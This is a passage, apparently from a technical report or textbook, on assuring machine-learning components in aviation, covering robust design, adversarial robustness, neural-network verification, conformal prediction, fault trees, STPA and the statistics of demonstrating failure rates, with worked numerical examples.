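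When engineers use a surrogate to choose load cases, the cases they reject matter too. If the surrogate ranks 10,000 combinations of speed, weight and gust and the engineers analyse only the 100 it ranks worst, the other 9,900 remain unverified. A surrogate that provably overestimates the load would solve this, because engineers could safely discard any case it places below the limit.

Every flight contributes to the result of the fuel tank calculation, so full verification would mean running the original simulation for every flight, and the surrogate would save no computation. The company could instead check a sample. If 300 randomly chosen flights contained no unsafe error, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all flights have one. This evidence would be useful but would not amount to full verification, so the tool would still need some qualification.

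Qualification shows in advance that a tool is reliable enough for its intended use. This suits a conventional tool such as the code generator behind the helicopter weight estimator, because its developers can specify the correct output for each kind of input. A learned surrogate has no such specification, so its qualification would probably resemble learning assurance, with a stated range of designs, controlled data and tests of generalisation. MODEL-SI found that this is neither easy nor cheap. The expense is easier to justify for a surrogate used on many aircraft than for one used on a single project. The draft of ISO 22440, an international standard on AI and functional safety, includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

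For a final design, checking is therefore usually the better choice, provided that the check is independent of the surrogate. The full simulation is an obvious candidate, but the surrogate learned from it, so the two can share errors. If both contain the same wrong joint stiffness, they will agree, and only a comparison with physical tests can reveal the mistake.

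## Robust design and the robustness of neural networks

A full simulation removes the surrogate's error, but it still calculates the performance of one ideal aircraft in one set of conditions. Real parts are slightly thicker or thinner than designed, and the air is hotter or colder than assumed. Robust design means choosing a design whose performance changes little when conditions, materials or manufacture vary.

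### Choosing a design that varies less

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi popularized the method by dividing the variables into two groups. Control factors are those the designer sets, such as the thickness of a wing skin. Noise factors are those the designer can't control, such as air temperature, or that would be too expensive to control, such as small differences between manufactured parts. *Design Under Uncertainty* describes Taguchi's method as setting the controllable parameters to reduce the uncertainty from the uncontrollable ones. In a Taguchi experiment, engineers test each combination of control factors under several combinations of noise factors, then compare the average result and its spread.

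An optimiser can do the same with the objective

minimise μ(x) + k · σ(x)

Here x stands for the control factors, μ is the average of some undesirable quantity such as fuel use, and σ is its standard deviation as the noise factors vary. A larger k gives more weight to bad days. Running thousands of simulations for every design would be slow, so engineers often estimate σ from the slopes of the performance function f. For independent noise factors zᵢ with standard deviations σᵢ, the first-order estimate is

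σ² ≈ Σ (∂f/∂zᵢ)² · σᵢ²

Suppose an invented engine has one control factor x, and its fuel use in kilograms on a standard flight is

fuel = 2,000 + 100 · (x − 1)² + 40 · x · z

where z is the air temperature, measured in standard deviations from its average. On an average day z is 0, and the best choice is x = 1. But the slope with respect to z is 40x, so σ is 40x too. With k = 3, the engineers minimise 2,000 + 100(x − 1)² + 120x, which gives x = 0.4.

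| Design | Average fuel | Standard deviation | Fuel on a day three standard deviations hotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum (x = 1) | 2,000 kg | 40 kg | 2,120 kg |
| Robust optimum (x = 0.4) | 2,036 kg | 16 kg | 2,084 kg |

The robust engine burns more fuel on the 93% of days that are less than 1.5 standard deviations hotter than average. An airline might still prefer it if the aircraft must always carry enough fuel for the hottest days. The engineers have this choice only because x and z appear in the same term. If heat added 40z whatever the value of x, the two optima would coincide. This is why Taguchi designed experiments to find control factors that change the effect of the noise.

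The first-order estimate is exact here because fuel use is linear in z, but it can be badly wrong where a function curves. At a local minimum, the slope is zero, so the formula predicts no variation, even though any small move away from the minimum increases the function's value.

### Safety factors and the probability of failure

Mourelatos, in *Reliability and Robustness in Engineering Design*, calls a design reliable if it meets all its performance targets despite the variation. Reliability-based optimisation looks for the cheapest such design:

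minimise cost(x), subject to P(load > strength) ≤ p

A designer can ask for both properties, as *Introducing Uncertainty in Multidiscipline Ship Design* did for the conceptual design of a bulk carrier. The study turned the constraints into limits on probability and made the objective depend on the mean and variance.

The older and simpler protection is a safety factor, the ratio of strength to load. Suppose a strut carries an average load of 100 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 10, and its strength averages 150 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The safety factor is 1.5. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the margin between them averages 50 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. The strut breaks if the margin falls below zero, which is four standard deviations below its average and has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. If the load's standard deviation is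 20 instead, the same safety factor gives a probability of about 1 in 100. Reliability-based optimisation would raise the average strength to about 185 to bring the probability back to 3 in 100,000.

A fixed factor can be used without knowing the distributions. This is an advantage because probabilities this small depend on the far tails, where engineers have few measurements. In certification, the factor of 1.5 applies to the highest load expected in service, so real structures have more margin than this strut.

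### How far the analogy with networks goes

Each of these ideas has a counterpart in machine learning, but none of the pairs matches exactly.

| Robust design | Neural network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise factor | Change to the input, such as sensor noise | Engineers can often measure how air temperature varies, but not how every pixel varies |
| Tolerance on a part | Perturbation set, the stated range of changes | An inspector can reject a part that is out of tolerance, but a camera has to accept the weather |
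| Worst-case design | Adversarial training | The worst load on a simple structure lies at a known extreme, while the worst input to a network has to be searched for |
| Safety factor | Decision margin, the gap between the top two scores | The gap means little until engineers know how fast the scores can change |

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody has chosen to make a network fail. The simplest attack uses the slope of the training error with respect to each input value:

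x′ = x + ε · sign(slope)

Every input value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Stronger attacks repeat this in many smaller steps.

Such changes do much more harm than random noise of the same size. For example, if a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each with weight w, and each input moves by ε in a random direction, the movements mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by 100εw. If an attacker picks the directions, the sum can change by 10,000εw. An allowance of three standard deviations would cover a change of 300εw, about 3% of the worst case. A network can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail for a change no larger than the noise.

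It is debatable whether worst-case robustness matters in an aircraft that nobody is attacking. Natural disturbances, such as dust on a camera, are not chosen to do the most harm, so the worst case is a pessimistic description of them. But a limit on the worst case holds whatever the distribution of the noise, which is useful when nobody has measured that distribution.

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error within a perturbation set Δ:

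minimise, over the weights, the average of max[loss(x + δ) for δ in Δ]

At each training step, a program looks for the most harmful change to each example, and the network trains on the changed example. This usually lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs, much as the robust engine used more fuel on most days. It also doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search can miss the worst change.

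### A proof by hand

To prove robustness, engineers have to bound the output for every input in the perturbation set. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to do this on paper:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose both inputs are 1.5, which gives y = 3, but each may be wrong by up to 0.5. The requirement is that y stays above 1.8 for all x₁ and x₂ between 1 and 2.

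**Interval bounds.** The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 2 and 4, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y therefore lies between 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 0 = 4. The lower bound of 1 doesn't prove the requirement. It doesn't disprove it either, because the bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 2.

**A tighter relaxation.** Linear methods avoid some of this by keeping track of the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, because that sum is never negative. The formula for h₂ has a bend at zero, so the method replaces it with a straight line that is never below it: h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Then

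y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 1.5

This is better than 1, but still not enough.

The remaining looseness comes from the bend, so a complete solver treats each side of the bend as a separate case. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is at least 2, which proves the requirement.

With enough time, a complete solver always finds either a proof or a counterexample. But each unit that could be on either side of its bend may double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce about a billion. Modern programs therefore calculate linear bounds first and split a unit into its two cases only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound.

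Ducoffe and colleagues measured how much time such combinations save on their Airbus surrogate, a network with two layers of 165 units that predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads. They required that changing the loads by up to 5% change no stress by more than 5%, or by more than a fixed amount if the stress was small. They first ran an attack at each of 1,000 test points to look for a violation. Where the attack found none, they used linear bounds to try to prove that the requirement held, then ran a complete solver on the points that were still undecided.

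| Step | After 2 passes through the training data | After 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 points refuted in 10.7 s | 448 refuted in 11.5 s |
| Linear bounds | 554 proved in 2.0 s | 529 proved in 1.9 s |
| Complete solver | 4 proved in 3.9 s | 23 proved in 307 s |
| Complete solver alone, for comparison | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The combination was 16 times as fast for the first network and about three times as fast for the second. The attack also found every unstable point, so in this case the solver confirmed that the remaining points were stable but found no new failures.

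Both networks failed at over 40% of the points, which is more worrying. They were early research prototypes, but the requirement may also be stricter than the real structure can meet. Suppose one load contributes +100 to a stress and another contributes −80, for a total of 20. Raising the first load by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. An exact simulation would also fail this test. Engineers should check how sensitive the real structure is before they blame the network.

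### A certificate from the network's steepest slope

Solvers have to examine each input separately. A cheaper method uses one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the list of scores f(x) can change:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

The bars stand for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a classifier gives "runway" a score of 0.8 and "taxiway" 0.2. The decision can change only if the two scores meet. The shortest way for them to do so is for both to move by 0.3, a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.6/√2, or 0.42. Because the scores move at most L times as far as the input, no change to the input smaller than

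gap / (√2 · L)

can alter the decision. With L = 1, the certificate is 0.42.

For an image, this distance covers all the pixels together. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.42 allows all of them to change by almost 2 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal digital image, or a single value to change by 108 steps. In a one-megapixel colour image, which has three million values, the same distance allows each value to change by only a sixteenth of a step.

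In this formula, the certificate depends on the ratio of the gap to L, just as a safety factor depends on the ratio of strength to load. A high score alone is therefore not a safety factor. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 10, the gap grows from 0.6 to 6, but L also grows tenfold and the certificate stays at 0.42.

Engineers can find an upper limit for L by multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer. Five layers that each stretch their input by up to 3 give a limit of 3⁵ = 243, which shrinks the certificate to 0.0017. The true L may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is hard. Some developers therefore restrict every layer to a stretch of at most 1 during training, which again tends to reduce accuracy.

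### The bearing study and MLEAP

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023) describes a joint project in which EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace a part.

Collins also submitted three networks of this kind to an annual competition between verification programs. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, they have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 input values, a series of sensor readings over time. They have to meet three kinds of requirement:

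- **Robustness:** if between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40%, the estimate stays within set limits.
- **Monotonicity:** if the readings shift consistently in one direction by 5 to 20%, the estimate moves the way it should. A more worn bearing should not appear to have a longer life.
- **If-then rules:** if the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

Engineers want the first two to hold everywhere. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced these global requirements with local ones around the points of the test dataset to make the calculation manageable. They combined bounds on ranges of inputs with a search for counterexamples, and found the approach applicable. The local proofs may not cover a bearing whose readings fall between the test points, and they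 left to future work how well these proofs approximate the global requirement.

EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its learning assurance objectives, but the tools need to handle larger models. The results went into MLEAP, the research project on means of compliance. Its contractors experimented with speech recognition for air traffic control, damage detection in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), finds EASA's robustness requirements workable, but adds that most properties engineers can currently prove are local. Proofs for the whole input range are possible only in special cases with few inputs.

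The contractors also consider formal methods suitable for showing that a trained model is stable under small changes, but recommend combining them with statistical tests to explore rare and extreme inputs. They would accept field trials and expert judgement only with limited confidence, possibly for low-criticality functions. The terminology may confuse applicants because EASA's concept paper uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the international AI standards tend to call both "robustness".

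### What verification programs could handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI programming tool, Claude Code.

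| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right throughout a region of encounters |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robustness, monotonicity, if-then rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1 step of 255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The class stays the same under small pixel changes |
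| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The class stays the same after changes to one, several or all pixels |

Progress on the collision avoidance networks is clear. When researchers first analysed them, some problems took days and others never finished, but the competition allows 116 seconds for each. The overall score of 94% is less informative, because nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that tries one attack and then linear bounds, settled 46%.

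A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained specifically to be provable. "Proved" in the table means that the network classifies the image correctly and that α,β-CROWN showed no permitted change to the image can alter the answer.

| Image set and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved | Undecided after 1,000 s |
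|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training for 8 steps instead of 2 lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. The wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but this may be due to the program, which left some images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%. Even these figures are far below what a runway detector needs.

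A wrong proof would be worse than no proof. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the program in fourth place gave 94. An applicant that used such a program in place of tests would probably have to qualify the program as a tool. In the long term, the organisers want to require programs to write out each proof so that a simpler program could check it. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round numbers, so a requirement that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail in use. Rounding is also why one compiler setting changed the helicopter weight estimator's output.

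### Conformal prediction: an interval for the error

A robustness proof limits how much an output can change, but not its error. Conformal prediction addresses the error by adding an interval to each prediction. This interval resembles the tolerance interval that a factory calculates from a sample of parts, which should contain, say, 95% of production.

Suppose engineers have a finished weight estimator and 99 take-offs that they used for neither training nor tuning. They calculate the absolute error for each take-off and sort the errors from smallest to largest. In general, for n examples and a permitted miss rate α, they take the error at position

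(n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

For 95% coverage this is the 95th error. If it is 120 kg, they report every future estimate as plus or minus 120 kg.

The reasoning does not depend on the network or the distribution of its errors. If the next take-off is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, meaning that all orders of the 100 take-offs are equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the earlier errors.

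That assumption fails if a sensor ages, if the operator starts flying in the mountains, or if the 99 take-offs come from three helicopters and the next one from a fourth. Even when it holds, the 95% is an average over flights. Coverage could be 60% on the 10% of flights that take place in mountains and 98.9% on the others. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the true coverage of an interval computed from one set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. A factory's tolerance interval usually comes with a stated confidence level to allow for this variation.

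High confidence needs a lot of data here too. With a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list unless the list has at least 99,999 examples. MLEAP's contractors list conformal prediction among several analyses that can supplement bounds on generalisation. They found those bounds precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents an alternative from Collins that replaces statistical confidence with a mathematical guarantee on the generalisation error. This would remove the dependence on exchangeable data, but the method still has to work on networks large enough to be useful.

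### Fog is not a small change to every pixel

The most serious objection to image robustness proofs concerns the perturbation set. A droplet on the lens changes a few pixels completely, glare erases part of the picture, and fog changes nearly all of it in a coordinated way. A simple formula for fog is

brightness in fog = t · brightness in clear air + (1 − t) · brightness of the fog

where t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose the runway surface has a brightness of 0.3, its white markings 0.6 and the fog 0.9. With t = 0.5, the surface rises to 0.60 and the markings to 0.75. The surface has changed by 77 steps of 255, compared with 1 to 8 steps in the competition's image proofs.

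Allowing every pixel to change by 77 steps would not solve the problem, because the set would then include images in which the surface and markings both have a brightness of 0.45 and the runway is invisible. No detector could pass such a test or should have to, since the markings are still visible at half their contrast in the real fog.

A better reply is to define the set with a physical model. Engineers can add the fog formula to the network as a first layer whose only input is t. A proof for all t from 0.5 to 1 then covers every density of that fog over that image, without including any impossible pictures. Existing programs can process the formula because it is linear in t. In reality t falls with distance, so the engineers would also need the distance to each point in the picture, and they would have to validate the fog model like any other simulation.

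Several of the competition's problem sets go in this direction. One covers how an indoor scene changes when the camera moves, but only for movements of about 0.01 millimetres or turns of 0.00025 degrees. A camera on an aircraft vibrates far more than that. The problem set also converts the movement into a separate range for each pixel, which loses the information about how pixels change together that made the physical description useful.

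Other work puts a learned image generator in front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof can then cover a range of positions instead of only images close to one photograph. However, it covers only images that the generator can produce.

A network can also be stable and still be wrong. One that always outputs "no runway" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation can change its output. The classifier that mistook an unfamiliar green LED for a blue one might have been proved robust at that input even though it gave the wrong colour.

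Engineers can avoid this problem when they can specify the right answer. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins researchers analysed a Boeing collision avoidance network this way. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

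Cofer would therefore begin with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs. Proofs or extremely dense testing might justify using these networks in functions up to DAL A, well above the draft industry standard's limit of DAL C. Cofer excludes vision networks because they are too large and their requirements are too hard to write.

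## Risk analysis: failure rates, hazards and common causes

When engineers cannot prove that a network is right, a company has to justify estimates of how often it will be wrong and how much harm each mistake could do. Aviation has standard methods for this. This section applies them to Daedalean's traffic detector, which shows the pilot other aircraft, using invented hazard ratings and probabilities.

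### From a hazard to a failure budget

Engineers start with the functional hazard assessment and leave the causes of each failure condition for later.

| Failure condition | Effect on the pilot | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stops and the display announces it | Goes back to an unaided lookout | Minor |
| A working display omits an approaching aircraft | May look outside less and see it late | Major |
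| The display shows an aircraft that is not there | Distraction, perhaps a needless turn | Minor |
| The display shows an aircraft in the wrong place | May turn towards it | Major |

A blank screen is less dangerous than a working screen with an aircraft missing, because the pilot knows not to rely on it.

Misclassifications can have very different effects. When Luettig and colleagues assessed their system for identifying devices plugged into an aircraft computer, they judged that confusing two LED colours was harmless. But mistaking another device for an LED was potentially catastrophic, because the system might power the device wrongly and start a fire. Each mistake counts as one error in an accuracy score, so engineers have to measure dangerous errors separately.

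The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces one failure condition, the top event, down to the basic events that could cause it. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 and Boeing then developed it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026). At an OR gate, any one of several events is enough to cause the event above, so small probabilities roughly add up. At an AND gate, all of them must happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

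Suppose the top event is "a working display omits an approaching aircraft", and the limit is the usual 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure condition. If hidden faults in the camera and the computer each contribute 10⁻⁶, the network can contribute at most 8 × 10⁻⁶. If an aircraft that needs a warning comes into view once every ten hours, the network can miss at most one in 12,500 of these aircraft.

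Daedalean's published tracking rate of more than 95% would allow the network to miss up to one aircraft in 20, which is 625 times the permitted rate. The comparison is rough, since the published figure covers all traffic and the encounter rate is a guess, but no plausible encounter rate would close the gap. Adding an AND gate for the pilot's lookout wouldn't close it either, because if pilots overlook half of the aircraft that the network misses, the permitted miss rate only doubles. The company would have to define the function more modestly, as a supplement to the pilot's lookout that finds most aircraft. An occasional miss would then leave pilots no worse off than having no display, provided that they look outside as much as they would without one.

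### Wrong answers from a network that works

Putting a network into a fault tree departs from normal practice. The industry's recommended method includes hardware failures but leaves out software errors, because software has no failure rate. A network that overlooks a white glider in front of a cloud still works as its developers built it, and would overlook the glider again given the same image.

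Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, justifies the departure this way. The network is deterministic, but the images that reach it are not predictable, so its wrong answers have a long-run frequency:

P(wrong answer) = sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

The randomness comes entirely from the inputs, so the probability of failure depends on both the network and its surroundings. Engineers can usually carry over a valve's failure rate from one route to another, but they can't do this with a network. For example, suppose a detector misses 5% of gliders and 0.1% of other aircraft. It misses about 0.2% of all aircraft where gliders make up 2% of the traffic, but the same detector misses about 2% in a gliding area where they make up 40%.

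Different industries use different words for such a wrong answer. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) counts a failure on an input if the output's error exceeds the limit in the requirements. A worked example of the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800 from BSI, the British standards body, attributes AI errors to "functional insufficiencies". EASA uses "failure modes" for learned components, but says in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further work.

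Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Engineers list each part, the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure and how it could be detected.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Stops | Blank display | The pilot sees it |
| Camera | Image freezes | Old traffic stays on the display | Software compares successive images |
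| Network | Reports an aircraft that is not there | False symbol | The pilot looks outside |
| Network | Misses an aircraft | Nothing on the display | Only another sensor or the pilot's own lookout could reveal it |

Engineers identify a camera's failure modes from its construction and service records. Nobody can derive a neural network's failure modes by examining its weights, so engineers start from the possible wrong outputs and then look for images that cause them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second joint report by EASA and Daedalean, describes a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The network had been trained on images of a helicopter type whose rotor mast is shaped rather like a cone.

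### Harm without a fault

Hazards can also arise when every part does what its requirements specify. Rushby (1993) notes in *Critical System Properties* that even a correctly operating computer can have serious consequences if its requirements are flawed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding such cases by treating safety as a control problem.

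Analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, here a mid-air collision. They draw the control loop: the pilot steers the aircraft, the aircraft's movement changes what the camera sees, and the display informs the pilot's next decision. They then consider each control action, such as a turn away from traffic, and ask how it could be unsafe:

- The pilot does not turn although the aircraft are on a collision course.
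- The pilot turns towards the other aircraft.
- The pilot turns too late.
- The pilot stops turning too soon.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons. A pilot might stop turning because the other aircraft passed in front of a cloud, the network missed it for two seconds, and its symbol disappeared. The camera worked, the network stayed within its permitted miss rate, and the display correctly removed an aircraft it no longer had data for. The analysts would then add a requirement for the display to keep the symbol for a few seconds and mark it as old. A fault tree for a missing aircraft might not have led to this requirement, because the display was showing the aircraft when the pilot needed the first warning.

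STPA fits learned components fairly well because it does not require a broken part or a failure rate, but without failure rates it cannot show that a hazard is rare enough. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning. It proposes extending the control loops to include data collection and training, so that analysts also ask, for example, who would notice if the training images contained no gliders.

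### How many hours a failure rate takes

To put a number on the network, a company could simply operate it and count failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−pt). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this probability must be no more than 5%:

e^(−pt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours | One system running without a break |
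|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7/p. If the company then retrains the network to correct the failure, it strictly has to restart the test, because the retrained network is a new network.

In 1993, two papers argued that the highest levels of software reliability cannot feasibly be demonstrated. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they remove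 bugs. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that must be removed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A third approach is to run several programs and compare their answers, but this only works if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as long.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial belief as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with practically no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another s hours after t hours without a failure is

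t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. After a million hours without failure, the chance of surviving the next million hours is therefore only even, and the chance of failure in the next hour is about one in a million. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

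Butler and Finelli note that the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years if a system receives an input only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. This could help a network that runs once per flight, but not a traffic detector that analyses ten images a second. Developers can run thousands of simulated flights in parallel, where the right answer to each image is known, but the result then depends on the quality of the simulated images.

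### Starting with more than ignorance

Assessors always have some opinion of a program before they test it. A program that went through DO-178C, or for which engineers have proved important properties, deserves more trust than an unknown one, but it is hard to express that trust as a number without making the number up. If an assessor has to be nearly certain of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate before the test for the calculation to give 10⁻⁹ after it, the test has contributed almost nothing.

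Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much the assessor has to assume. The assessor states one belief that the evidence supports, and the calculation then takes the most pessimistic distribution of failure rates that fits it. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a program contains no fault that could cause the failure. In general, for a confidence θ and t failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next hour is at most

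(1 − θ) / (e · θ · t), where e ≈ 2.718

A bound of 10⁻⁹ takes about 41 million hours with θ = 0.9 and 3.7 million with θ = 0.99. These are bounds on average risk rather than 95% confidence limits, so the hours are not directly comparable with the three billion in the table, but the reduction is large.

This argument depends on the possibility that the program is perfect. That is believable for a short piece of conventional code, but no one believes that a neural network that detects aircraft in camera images never misses one. An assessor might be 90% confident that the network's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the most pessimistic distribution would then put the true rate at 10⁻⁵, and no amount of failure-free testing would bring the estimate below that. For a traffic detector, prior evidence can therefore support a moderate claim but not an extreme one.

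### What a test set proves

Most evidence about a network comes from test images instead of flight hours. The simplest generalisation bound for such evidence comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test cases, it gives

P(|true error − measured error| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is √(ln(40)/20,000), or 1.4 percentage points. If the detector misses an aircraft in 0.5% of the test images, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.9%. The inequality holds for any error rate, so its bound is loose for a network that is almost always right. If the detector missed nothing in 10,000 independent images, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its miss rate.

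This calculation works because the team fixed the network before it saw the test images. It cannot use the training images in the same way, because training chose the weights to suit them. A bound for training data has to hold for every network that training could have produced:

ε = √((ln(N) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Here N is the number of possible networks and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong, such as 5%. The toy runway network has 65,730 weights and biases, each stored in 32 bits, which gives 2^2,103,360 possible settings. With 10,000 training images, the bound is about 850 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take about four billion images. The bound is loose because it also covers settings that merely memorise the training images, even if training would never arrive at them.

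The same formula gives the added uncertainty from reusing a test set. If a team finalizes 100 versions of its network before testing any of them, then picks the best on the same 10,000 images, N is 100 and the uncertainty grows only from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. The calculation no longer applies if the team adjusts each version after seeing the previous one's result.

EASA suggests using generalisation bounds as a safety margin. The applicant adds the bound to the measured error, converts the result into a probability for each failure mode, and works out how the rest of the system changes that probability. If the margin is too large to meet the target, the applicant has to change the training or the system. EASA also warns that these errors are averages, so it wants applicants to find the regions of the ODD where the network performs worst.

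### From frames to hours

An error rate per image has to be converted to a failure rate per hour. Butler and Finelli's conversion counts every wrong output as a failure. At 10 inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight then allows one wrong output in about 360 trillion inputs. A traffic detector does not have to be that good, because missing traffic in one image does no harm if the detector finds it in the next image a tenth of a second later.

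Suppose the detector misses a visible aircraft in one image in 1,000, and the display drops an aircraft after three misses in a row. An hour with an aircraft in view has 36,000 images. If the misses are independent, the expected number of times that three follow each other is

36,000 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 0.000036

Now suppose that the average miss rate is the same, but each miss makes the next one 50% likely:

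36,000 × 10⁻³ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 9

This is 250,000 times the figure for independent misses. (A run of four misses counts twice here, so the nine come from about 4.5 separate runs.) If the chance of one miss following another were only 10%, the figure would still be 0.36, or 10,000 times the independent one.

Cima and colleagues describe how both situations arise. Sometimes a network fails on one isolated image, and changing a single pixel might correct the error. The network is then no more likely than usual to fail on the next image. In other cases, the aircraft is in a region where the network had few training examples or the task is harder, such as when a distant helicopter appears against dark trees. The aircraft will probably still be in that region in the next image, so the network is more likely to fail again.

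The tracking software that joins detections into a path usually assumes that errors average zero and are uncorrelated over time, so it works worst in the difficult parts of the operating conditions. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to measure errors separately in different parts of those conditions. Testing on whole encounters and counting how often the display drops an aircraft is a more direct check. Each encounter then counts as one test case, so 10,000 images from 50 encounters are closer to 50 cases than to 10,000.

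### A sign detector in a fault tree

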